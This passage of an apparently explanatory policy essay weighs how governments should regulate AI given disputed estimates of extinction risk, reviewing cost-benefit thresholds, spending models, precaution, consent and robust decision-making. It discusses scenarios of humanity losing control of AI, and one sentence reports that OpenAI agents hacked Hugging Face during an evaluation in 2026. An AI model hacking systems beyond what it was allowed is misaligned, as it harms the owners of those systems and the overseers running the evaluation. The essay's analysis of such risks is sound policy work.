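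The example leaves a lot out. It values a 3% risk by scaling up what people pay to avoid tiny risks, though few people could pay $300,000. The tournament's figures cover the period to 2100, by which time most of today's adults will have died of other causes. The example also ignores discounting, which gives later benefits less weight. If the benefit came ten years after the cost and the government discounted it by 7% a year, the break-even probability would roughly double, to 0.1%. Finally, the example assumes that the rule doesn't deprive anyone of the benefits of better AI.

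### How much to spend

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, offers a model in which people cannot spend more than they have. Jones starts from Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. The analogy is only suggestive, as Jones admits, because there is little sign that 4% was the right amount.

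In the model, a typical person divides their income between ordinary consumption and reducing the risk of extinction. After some years, ten in the baseline, humanity either dies out or survives, and if it survives the person enjoys the rest of their life. Spending on safety has diminishing returns, while each dollar given up hurts more than the last. The best amount is the point where one more dollar costs as much in lost consumption as it gains in expected survival. If *s* is the share of income that goes to reducing risk, this happens when

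*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*.

Here *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, *δ* is the risk, and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. If a life is valued at $10 million, *v* is about 180. For the others, Jones uses values he considers cautious, 0.01 for *η* and 1% for *δ*. The right-hand side is then 1.8%, so the person should spend a little under 2% of income.

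The full model gives much higher figures. In its baseline, the risk is 1% if nobody does anything, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The baseline gives no weight to future generations. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Halving either the initial risk or the value of a life cuts the best share to 8.3%. If spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, the share falls to 5.9%.

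Jones also ran the model 10 million times with random inputs, drawing the initial risk from between 0 and 2% and varying the effectiveness of spending from zero to very high. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. In about 65% of the runs it was worth spending at least 1%, but in 33% the best amount was zero, mostly when the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. With the other inputs at their baseline values, lowering the risk to 0.1% is enough to make the best amount zero.

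Jones's equation gives spending of about 5% of GDP a year at the superforecasters' median of 0.38% and about 27% at the experts' median of 3%. Both shares are too high for the next decade, because the tournament's estimates cover the whole period to 2100 and Jones's risk falls within ten years. They still show that a dispute over probability can greatly change how much to spend even when it doesn't change whether to act. The threshold for spending anything is about 0.24%, uncomfortably close to the superforecasters' figure.

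Shulman and Thornley analyse a more concrete list of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They expect the measures to cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. That reduction would save about 181,500 American lives on average. Even at a low value of $7 million each, those lives would be worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after ten years of discounting at 7%. The 0.1-point reduction is their own judgement, though they consider it a low bar and think 0.5 is more realistic. On their cautious assumptions, the measures would still pay for themselves if the reduction were only a little over 0.06 points.

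Neither analysis gives much support for restrictions. Jones assumes that companies will develop AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI, all of it for research and governance work, so most of their $400 billion goes to other dangers. A government could follow their advice without stopping anyone from publishing a model. To defend a ban in the same way, it would have to show that the ban lowers the risk and count what people lose by it.

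### Does the measure lower the risk?

How much of the risk a measure would remove is at least as uncertain as the risk itself. If the $500 rule removes a hundredth of the risk rather than a tenth, its break-even probability rises from 0.05% to 0.5%, and the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is too low to justify it. If the rule increases the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI to do, no probability of extinction can justify it, and the higher the probability, the more harm the rule can be expected to do.

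An analyst can average over a rule's possible effects. A rule with a 60% chance of cutting the risk by a fifth, a 20% chance of doing nothing and a 20% chance of raising it by a tenth will cut the risk by a tenth on average. But these three probabilities are also judgments, and people who couldn't agree about p(doom) are unlikely to agree about them.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) studies a rule that would keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling without delaying AI development by more than a year, since a longer delay might let a rival country take the lead. Whether a company can meet both limits depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured.

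Gan's scenario uses numbers from the AI Futures Project. At full speed, companies would take 18 months to get from an AI that automates software engineering to one that beats top human experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of permanently losing control of AI on the way. Without safety research, the danger from the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. Gan infers from the project's judgements that each halving would take at least 2.9 months, even if a company gave all its computing power to safety. The halvings would take about 17 months in total, and the deadline allows 30. If safety research is half as productive, no rule can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

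If it is at least 69% as productive, one strategy that works is for the company to spend a year doing only safety research, then resume its original schedule a year late. Computing power grows so fast that by then the schedule needs only an eighth of it, leaving the rest for safety. At 69%, this leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have got from AI over five years, including all the value from the first two years.

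But slowing AI development can do harm if safety research achieves nothing. Gan finds that, in that case, a rule reserving most computing power for customers and safety research would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the world would spend longer with each dangerous model.

Gan describes the inputs as judgements rather than estimates, so the 8% and the 75% are no more reliable than other p(doom) figures. The limits on productivity are more robust, because they stay the same whether the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, 10% or 5%, provided the ceiling falls in proportion. For a rule of this kind, an official might therefore learn more from measuring what safety research achieves than from another survey about extinction risk.

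### What delay costs

A rule that slows AI down also delays whatever good AI would have done. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might find treatments for most of what kills them, including ageing. Bostrom assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that they would have about 1,400 if everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that a superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it immediately raises life expectancy when

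(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

Bostrom does not recommend taking a 97% risk. In the calculation, a 1,400-year life is worth 35 times as much as a 40-year one, yet Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. The threshold also depends heavily on optimistic medical assumptions, and would fall to 33% if a superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life. In Bostrom's fuller models, where AI can become safer with time, the best choice is often to develop the technology quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before releasing it.

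The break-even formula can account for delay by adding the lost benefits to the cost. About 170,000 people die each day, which is about 0.75% of the world's population each year. Suppose the $500 rule also delays AI-designed medicine by a year. If that medicine would have prevented one in a hundred of the year's deaths, the delay costs each person another $750 or so, and the break-even probability rises to 0.125%. If it would have prevented one in ten, the delay costs $7,500 and the break-even probability is 0.8%, which is above the superforecasters' median and below the experts'. The rule is then justified on the experts' median but not on the superforecasters', whereas the choice between them made no difference when the rule cost only $500.

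So a high value on human life does not by itself favour restrictions. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases soon can use the same $10 million per life to argue against a delay, and this expectation is also a judgement about something that has never happened. An analysis that counts speculative deaths from AI but not speculative cures is biased towards restriction, and it is just as easy to bias one the other way by counting only the cures.

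### Future lives and Pascal's wager

Blaise Pascal argued that believing in God is rational even if God's existence is very improbable, because the reward would be infinite. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same reasoning behind the view that extinction risk should always come first. If extinction is unimaginably bad because it prevents all future human lives, then multiplying that loss by even a tiny probability gives an enormous expected loss.

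If the future could hold a million times as many people as are alive today, and a government values each of them as much as a present citizen, the break-even probability of the $500 rule falls from 0.05% to one in 2 billion. Evidence about the risk then hardly matters, since nobody could show that the probability is lower than that.

Shulman and Thornley are worried about catastrophes themselves, but they reject this argument as a basis for government policy because it would also justify extreme measures. A government that accepted it might cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies whose residents could rebuild civilisation, and its citizens would soon vote it out. Shulman and Thornley want the government to count what people alive today are willing to pay to reduce their own risk. Future generations would then matter to policy to the extent that present citizens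 are willing to pay for them. In Jones's model, even concern for only as many future people as are alive now raises optimal spending on reducing the risk from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP.

Counting only present lives largely removes the problem of tiny probabilities. If a life is valued at $10 million, a rule that costs $500 per person cannot be worth it when the risk is below 0.005%, even if it removes the risk completely. But Narayanan and Kapoor also object that, with billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk would imply that governments should spend vastly more on safety and consider stopping AI development. They think it would be very unwise to do this on so little evidence.

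Pascal's problem does not arise here, because 1% is not a tiny probability. Most people would go to a lot of trouble to avoid a 1% chance of dying in the next few years. Narayanan and Kapoor are really objecting to the estimate, and they have a point, since an estimate that is ten times too high makes the benefits of a rule look ten times too large. An official who ranks many speculative dangers by expected loss will also tend to put the most exaggerated ones at the top. Defenders of expected value can respond by lowering estimates that rest on weak evidence, but deciding how much to lower them also takes judgement.

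### Who pays

Per-person costs and benefits are averages, and a restriction rarely costs everyone the same. Suppose the whole $165 billion fell on a million people who build AI models or depend on them for their work. Each would lose $165,000. At the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, each would gain safety worth $3,800, the same as everyone else. The rule would easily pass the test for the country as a whole, but every person it restricts would lose far more than they gained.

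Shulman and Thornley argue that under cost-benefit policies, citizens tend not to pay much more than is in their own interest. This is plausible for their list of measures, which a government would fund from general taxation, but it doesn't hold for a rule that puts a few people out of work.

Delay also benefits some people more than others. Bostrom notes that old or sick people should want superintelligence sooner than young, healthy people, because they may not otherwise live to see it. A five-year pause might be a sensible precaution for a 20-year-old, but it might mean that an 85-year-old dies before superintelligence could save them. Averaging over both people hides this conflict.

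Economists usually approve a measure if the people who gain could compensate those who lose, whether or not they do. In this example the government could fully compensate the million losers by taxing every American $500, and at a risk of 0.38% the average person would still come out ahead. That would deal with the unfairness, but a developer who puts the risk at 0.01% would still think that everyone had paid $500 for $100 worth of safety. The value of a statistical life reflects how much citizens care about their own survival, but the probability comes from the forecasters the government has chosen to believe.

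## The view that high stakes shift the burden of proof

If the developer who puts the risk at 0.01% is wrong, the mistake might kill everyone. Someone who overestimates the risk might deprive people of money and medicine, but humanity could recover from that error. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price argues that people who want to set the danger aside therefore have more to prove than people who want to take it seriously. The worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Narayanan and Kapoor instead put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions.

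Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, was responding to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that dismissed warnings about extinction as "fearmongering narratives". Price argues that some of the field's leading scientists had issued these warnings, and that *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to be so sure the warnings were wrong. Price doesn't claim that they are correct.

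### Shuttles and airliners

Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had caused seals in its booster rockets to fail. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals, had warned of a catastrophe six months earlier, and the day before the launch they spent hours arguing for a delay. Thiokol's managers agreed with the engineers at first, then overruled them under pressure from NASA.

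NASA's managers told the official inquiry that they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The NASA engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100 per launch. All 24 earlier shuttle missions had come back safely, but that was weak evidence against the engineers' estimate, because a 1 in 100 risk still gives a 79% chance of 24 safe flights in a row.

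For AI, Price suggests a stricter standard, based on commercial aviation. Airlines operate about 100,000 flights a day and have about three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per 10 million flights. Price offers this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that could wipe out humanity. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% is 38,000 times that limit, and the developer's 0.01% is 1,000 times it.

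It is unclear whether the equivalent of a flight in this comparison is the release of one model, a year of AI development or the whole transition to superintelligence. The comparison also leaves out the benefits. People accept far more danger from a heart operation than from a flight because they stand to gain more from it. So 1 in 10 million is not much use as a limit, though it shows how far the estimates in this debate are from the risks people accept elsewhere.

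### What each error costs

Price takes the underlying principle from Heather Douglas's *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*. Emergency rooms treat many people as possible heart attack patients who turn out to be fine, because sending home someone who is having a heart attack could be fatal. Criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. Even if the chance of error is the same in both places, they should require different amounts of evidence, because a false alarm does little harm in a hospital and great harm in a court.

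The principle can be written as a formula. If *A* is the cost of a false alarm, *B* is the cost of missing a real danger and *p* is the probability that the danger is real, then acting is better on average when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *A*, which means when

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *B*).

If missing a heart attack is 99 times as bad as testing a healthy patient, a hospital should test anyone whose risk is above 1%. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%.

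Douglas is mostly concerned with scientists, who also have to choose between errors. In a study completed in 1978, researchers gave rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant, and examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next 14 years, three other groups looked at the same slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had cancer. A scientist who is unsure about a slide has to decide which mistake to avoid. Missing tumours leads to weak regulation, and seeing tumours that aren't there leads to needless regulation. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Douglas notes that without a better experiment, a stricter statistical standard reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

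The stakes affect how much evidence is enough to justify a policy, but they are not evidence that extinction is more likely. If a forecaster raises an estimate to be on the safe side, and an official then applies a low threshold because the stakes are high, together they have counted the stakes twice.

Like the break-even calculation, the formula needs a probability, and Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can justify one to a sceptic. If they are right, a developer cannot establish that the risk is 0.01%, just as a forecaster cannot establish that it is 10%. Whichever side has to prove its case would then lose, so the choice of who bears the burden of proof would determine the policy.

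### Two objections to Price

One objection is that the *Challenger* engineers had objective probabilities and AI forecasters don't. Price replies that the difference is one of degree. Nobody had launched thousands of shuttles in the cold to measure how often they failed, and risk managers often have to use imprecise, contested probabilities based on expert judgement. They can't avoid this when doing nothing is itself an option.

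The last point seems right, but the difference of degree is large. As Price acknowledges, the Thiokol engineers had designed the system whose failure they predicted, and nobody has designed a superintelligence.

The other objection is that the principle would forbid almost everything, since anyone can imagine a catastrophe and give it a tiny probability. Philosophers call a version of this problem "Pascal's mugging", after a thought experiment in which a mugger gets money by making an absurdly large promise or threat. One NASA manager complained similarly about the engineers' caution: "When do you want me to launch – next April?" Price thinks the objection is reasonable in general and would rely on experts to pick out the credible dangers. But he replies that the probabilities people claim in the case of AI are far from tiny.

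This reply relies on estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor consider inflated, but it would fail only if the estimates were extremely inflated. If the experts' median of 3% were 1,000 times too high, the real risk would still be 300 times Price's aviation limit. Larger errors are possible, though. In the survey with the lightning example, changing the question lowered the public's median answer by a factor of about 600,000. A correction that large would reduce 3% to 1 in 20 million, which is below Price's limit.

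### The precautionary principle

Environmental policymakers have argued about a similar idea, the precautionary principle, for decades. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) describes versions ranging from weak to strong. A weak one, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The stronger Wingspread Declaration of 1998 puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a potentially harmful activity. The table lists four versions that Sunstein takes from the legal scholar Richard Stewart and gives an example of how each might apply to AI.

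| Version | Rule for an activity that might do substantial harm | Possible rule for AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nonpreclusion | Uncertainty does not rule out regulation | Governments may require tests before anyone has shown that AI could cause extinction |
| Margin of safety | Keep the activity below the level at which harm is known or predicted | Companies stop well short of abilities that look dangerous |
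| Best available technology | Require the best protective technology unless supporters show there is no appreciable risk | Developers must use the best known safeguards |
| Prohibitory | Ban the activity unless supporters show there is no appreciable risk | Nobody may build a superintelligence without first showing that it is safe |

Some prominent AI researchers want something close to the prohibitory version. The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* describes a debate about a proposed moratorium on superintelligence that would last until there is broad scientific consensus and public support. The physicist Max Tegmark took the precautionary side. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, said in Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026) that companies must prove their systems are safe and benefit people. He added that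 "safe" is much harder to define for AI than for an aircraft.

Sunstein accepts the weak versions but argues that the strong ones give no guidance, because they forbid both a danger and the measures against it, which carry risks too. Longer drug trials protect patients from side effects, but other patients die waiting for the drug. A ban on nuclear power may increase the use of coal. Strict limits on arsenic in tap water may be so expensive that people switch to private wells, which can contain more arsenic. A halt to AI development would raise the same problem if it delayed cures.

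In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, the legal scholar Noah Sachs replies that the strong principle does not demand zero risk or ignore trade-offs. He sees its main benefit as requiring firms to research the dangers of their products before anyone gets hurt. AI developers could meet a burden like that, but not one that required them to show that the risk of extinction is below 1 in 10 million.

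Another reason to put the burden of proof on developers, which has little to do with the stakes, is that whoever creates a danger often holds most of the information about it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, takes this argument from a judge's dissent in a case about nuclear tests. It is a good reason to make AI companies test their models and publish the results. It is less useful for deciding whether people could control a superintelligence, because the companies don't know that either.

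Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, defends the principle against Sunstein's objection by requiring precautions to be proportionate. Steel divides proportionality into two requirements, consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a measure must not also count against that measure. Efficiency means choosing the cheaper of the measures that meet the first requirement. According to the book's reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Steel argues that climate change could be catastrophic but an effective carbon tax would not be, since it would lower world output by an estimated 1% to 3.5% by 2050. A principle that requires governments to prevent catastrophes therefore supports the tax and doesn't also count against it.

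Mandatory testing of AI models would pass in the same way, because nobody thinks a few months' wait for a new model is a catastrophe. A permanent halt is a harder case, because someone who expects AI to cure most diseases might call the loss of those cures catastrophic. And if Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restrictions raise existential risk is even plausible, a principle against plausible catastrophes would forbid both the halt and the technology. Whether the principle allows a halt therefore depends on what counts as a catastrophe, which the reviewer complains Steel never makes clear.

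Another approach is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, without using probabilities. This rule is called maximin. In an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, one option gives you either $100 or a bullet, and the other gives you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, you should take the second. Following John Rawls, Gardiner limits the rule to cases where there are no reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable and people care little about what they would gain by taking the risk. A Lawfare article recommends maximin for AI. But Sunstein points out in *‘We simply do not know’* that eliminating AI's worst outcomes would also mean losing extraordinary gains in health, safety and income, so Gardiner's condition about gains doesn't hold. It might hold for one especially dangerous system, if safer AI could provide most of the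 same benefits.

### Risk without consent

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), Häggström imagines a family in a taxi approaching a drawbridge that is starting to rise. The driver asks whether to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carries a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The family would refuse. Häggström points out that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked almost none of the eight billion people whose lives the company's models might put at risk. Russell similarly criticizes governments, calling it a "total dereliction of duty" to let private companies gamble with everyone's lives (Bove, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, 2026).

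This argument depends less on whether anyone's p(doom) is accurate, because some developers themselves say the danger is real. Dario Amodei has put the risk at 10–25%, and according to the campaign group ControlAI, the heads of the biggest AI companies signed a 2023 statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Narayanan and Kapoor object to restricting people on the basis of beliefs they can reasonably reject, but these developers don't reject the belief. A driver who thinks there is a 10% chance the brakes have failed and drives through a crowd anyway is reckless, even if the brakes turn out to be fine.

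A developer's beliefs are still not enough to justify a law. If a man thought his whistling had a 10% chance of ending the world, he would be wrong to whistle, but no government should ban whistling. A government would need some evidence that AI is dangerous, and developers' opinions are only part of that evidence. The argument also doesn't apply to developers who put the risk near zero. If governments restricted only developers who gave high estimates, companies would soon stop giving estimates.

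The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for how much risk a person would accept, and puts his own at 2%, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a number to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. Aaronson's willingness to take a 2% risk also doesn't commit anyone else to it. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that the moral views of AI company employees are far from typical, which is a reason not to let them decide for everyone.

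Asking everyone for consent would be impractical, though. Häggström accepts that no large engineering project could go ahead if each person had a veto, as a patient does over an operation. He prefers democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. Even that would be incomplete, because the more than 95% of humanity who live outside the United States have no say in an American election.

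Bostrom rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and prefers one with a dangerous operation. Surgeons ask for their patients' consent, but a reader commenting on Bostrom's paper objected that the analogy gives the patient's wishes no role and lets a planner decide when to operate. Someone who would rather live another 40 years than gamble on living 1,400 could not refuse the operation.

Bostrom's defenders could answer that sick people haven't agreed to wait for a cure either. Steel explains that passing a regulation is an action, so a government is responsible for the harm its regulation causes. Defenders of precaution therefore can't rely on the claim that exposing people to danger is worse than failing to save them. Lack of consent counts against a careless halt as well as careless development, though exposing a healthy person to a new danger seems worse than delaying a treatment that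 doesn't exist yet.

Companies also defend themselves by arguing that if they stopped, someone else would build the technology anyway. *How reasonable is taking extinction risk*, a LessWrong discussion, notes that a single lab has little power to pause AI worldwide. According to Bove, Russell believes that the heads of the main companies all want to "disarm" but can't do so alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would replace them. This may excuse a company for carrying on, but it is a poor argument against regulation. If each company would stop provided the others did, a rule binding them all would give them what they want.

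Dean Ball, who argues against a ban in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs Dean Ball*, suspects that no leading AI company would release a model that seemed capable of overthrowing the US government. That may be true, but a model can do damage before its release. In 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face during an evaluation.

### A low bar for what?

Price criticises people for dismissing the risk but doesn't say which restrictions would be justified. Taking a risk seriously can mean studying it. *Probing the Improbable* (2008), a paper on unlikely disasters with high stakes, gives the example of asteroids. Large impacts are very rare, but governments spend a lot of money on assessing the danger, and hardly anyone gives up any freedom for it.

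Restrictions take away freedom, and criminal law shows that high stakes can raise the standard of proof as well as lower it. Courts demand strong proof because a conviction can ruin an innocent person's life, but this caution has serious disadvantages for society. Laudan (2015), in *When the ‘Not-Guilty’ Falsely Pass for Innocent*, calculates that if half the defendants acquitted at trial are guilty, about 7,500 guilty people go free, and suspects the true number is higher. A developer facing a halt could ask for a similarly high standard of proof.

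The comparison with criminal trials has limits. A halt would take away the developer's livelihood, but it wouldn't brand them a criminal or put them in prison. Governments also stop people from driving until they pass a test, without proving that each is dangerous. And the crimes committed by people who were wrongly acquitted do far less harm than extinction would.

Hospitals and courts both use more than one threshold for evidence. A doctor will order a blood test on a slight suspicion of a heart attack, but wouldn't operate on the same evidence. The police can start asking questions after a tip that would never persuade a jury. A false alarm does more harm when it leads to drastic action than when it leads to further investigation, so it makes sense to require stronger evidence for drastic action. Sunstein suggests a similar approach for the weak precautionary principle, with weak evidence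 supporting research, somewhat stronger evidence supporting disclosure and still stronger evidence supporting controls.

High stakes also lower the bar for coercion, though by less. Suppose a needless reporting rule would be a millionth as bad as extinction and a needless halt a hundredth as bad. If either measure would remove the danger completely, which is generous to the reporting rule, the formula justifies the rule at a probability of one in a million and the halt at about 1%. An official could then require reports without deciding whether to believe the superforecasters or the AI experts, but would have to decide before ordering a halt, because the superforecasters' median estimate is 0.38% and the AI experts' is 3%.

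## The view that policy should not depend on a single probability

Some people on both sides of the dispute over p(doom) want governments to choose policies without first settling the dispute. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor recommended policies that do more good than harm even if the risk of extinction is negligible. They developed the idea in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025.

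Narayanan and Kapoor expect the disagreement to last, because people who fear superintelligence and people who see AI as an ordinary technology interpret the same evidence differently. They also doubt that governments can compromise between the two views. Limiting powerful AI to a few companies might make a superintelligence easier to control, but it would give those companies a great deal of power over everyone else. Spreading AI widely has the opposite effects. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want robust policies, meaning ones that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong.

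### Measures that help either way

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly recommend resilience, a society's ability to keep working through a shock. Some measures, such as protecting the free press, have little to do with AI. Others prepare governments and researchers to respond, for instance by hiring technical experts, funding research on AI risks and requiring developers to be open about high-stakes systems. They also want early warning systems, mandatory accident reporting, and legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers. They call all of these "no regret" policies. They are more cautious about promoting open models, which would make a superintelligence harder to control if anyone built one. They favour promoting open models for now, provided governments are ready to change course.

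Their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute contains more specific proposals. Governments could help schools, hospitals and power companies use AI to find weaknesses in their computer systems, and pay outsiders who report flaws. They could also guard against engineered diseases by improving the screening of orders for synthetic biology products and tracking dangerous materials. These measures would also work against attackers who don't use AI.

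Calling these policies "no regret" is a little generous, since screening costs money and a disclosure duty is still a restriction. It is also unclear who would carry them out. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and that the US government is bad at these things. A ban on a model needs only an order from the executive, which may be why bans are tempting.

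Still, people with very different forecasts agree on some measures. In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor wrote with three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, who think AI could transform the world within a decade. All five wanted developers to disclose their safety measures and submit to independent audits. They wanted governments to build expertise and watch for companies secretly using AI to improve AI very quickly. They also agreed that current AI systems should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres.

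The agreement covers what to do first, and it may not last if AI becomes much more powerful. *AI 2027* predicts that other controls will fail at that point unless someone has solved alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce uncertainty as well as build resilience. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. A 10% chance of nuclear war is different, because more observations today would not reveal what future leaders will do. Narayanan and Kapoor think the danger of AI pursuing catastrophic goals is more like the asteroid, since research may show whether the assumptions behind it are true. This seems only partly right, because the danger also depends on which systems companies decide to build, and researchers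 cannot learn that by studying existing ones.

### The case against nonproliferation

Nonproliferation means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, through export controls, licences or bans on open models. Narayanan and Kapoor think it fails their test of robustness. If many applications depend on the same few models, a flaw in one model exposes all of them, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Safety research would also suffer, because only the employees of a few companies would have full access to the best systems.

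Narayanan and Kapoor also expect enforcement of AI nonproliferation to become steadily harsher. Nuclear nonproliferation has taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, even though nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck. A government determined to keep a dangerous capability from spreading might restrict open models first, then access to closed ones, and eventually require licenses for AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor ask supporters of nonproliferation to state in advance where they would stop.

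They accept some milder measures. Testing a model before release could give defenders time to prepare, and they regard export controls on chips as a modest measure, though not a very effective one. If such controls provide only a few months, they would want those months used to strengthen defences.

These points count mainly against using nonproliferation to stop criminals and terrorists. For someone who fears that a company will lose control of its own AI, the few leading companies matter most, and a few months might be enough to finish a safety test.

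Resilience was still Narayanan and Kapoor's main recommendation in 2026. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation and wrote that resilience "must become central". But they also plan to measure how close AI is to automating AI research, a step that many forecasts of sudden, explosive progress depend on.

### Asking for a policy instead of a number

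Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades and thinks it would very probably kill everyone, but he dislikes p(doom) as much as Narayanan and Kapoor do. In 2008 he was already advising people not to make a hunch look like a calculated probability. He would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think is necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction.

The policy someone supports reveals more about their views than a percentage does. Someone who proposes a worldwide halt evidently thinks nobody can make the technology safe in time, whereas a proposal for better computer security reflects a different concern. Two people who put the risk at 20% and 80% might also find that they want the same treaty.

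Readers objected that the proposal does not specify whether it means a treaty between governments, a national law or a decision by the companies. They also found "prevent" vague, because a policy might lower the risk to 10% or to 1%, and deciding which is low enough again requires a probability estimate. One defender replied that someone who asks how to fix a door wants to hear about the broken hinge, not the probability that a new one will work. The comparison is imperfect because people have experience fixing doors, while nobody has yet had to control a superintelligence.

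Liron Shapira, who hosts the debate show Doom Debates and asks guests for their p(doom), argues that this number often explains a person's policy position. When Max Tegmark and Dean Ball debated a ban on superintelligence, Tegmark gave a p(doom) above 90% and Ball gave one below 0.1%. Shapira thinks this gap accounts for most of their disagreement. He grants that arguing over whether the risk is 30% or 70% would waste time. He thinks it is more useful to know whether someone's estimate is between 10% and 90% or far outside that range, and more than a third of the show's guests are outside it.

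The two debaters' probability estimates do not show whether their beliefs about the risk or their beliefs about policy came first. Someone who distrusts regulators may be slow to believe in a danger that only regulators could deal with, and someone who already wants a ban may be quick to believe in it. But Shapira has a point against Yudkowsky's question about the minimum policy that would prevent extinction. The question clarifies the disagreement without reducing it, because someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can answer that existing law is nearly enough, and someone who puts it at 90% can answer that only a halt will do.

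### Testing policies against many futures

Planners in other fields have methods for choosing a policy when they can't agree on a forecast. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what can go wrong without them. Pandemic influenza was at the top of the British government's list of risks from 2008 to 2020. The government was right to expect a pandemic, but its plan depended too much on the details of the forecast and did not allow for a disease like Covid-19, which people without symptoms could spread.

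Robust decision-making starts from the policies instead. As Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, explains, it tests them against hundreds of plausible futures to find their weaknesses. In outline, planners

1. list a wide range of futures without ranking them by likelihood;
2. decide what would count as an acceptable result;
3. work out how each policy would do in every future;
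4. look for the conditions under which a policy fails;
5. change the policy, or combine it with another, and test it again.

An invented example illustrates this with three possible futures, in which the risk of extinction is 0.01%, 1% and 10%. A disclosure duty costs each person $10 and removes 2% of the risk. Mandatory testing costs $500 and removes 10%, like the rule in the earlier cost-benefit examples. A halt costs $50,000, mostly in lost benefits from AI, and removes 60%. If a life is again worth $10 million, each person's net gain or loss is as follows.

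| Policy | Risk of 0.01% | Risk of 1% | Risk of 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure duty | +$10 | +$1,990 | +$19,990 |
| Mandatory testing | −$400 | +$9,500 | +$99,500 |
| Halt | −$49,400 | +$10,000 | +$550,000 |

Only the disclosure duty does more good than harm in all three futures. If the risk is 10%, though, the duty lowers it only to 9.8% and testing only to 9%, and neither would satisfy anyone who believed the risk was that high. The halt does best at 1% and 10%, but at 0.01% it does people about 80 times as much harm as good. So none of these policies is robust across all three futures, at least for someone who requires a policy to make people reasonably safe.

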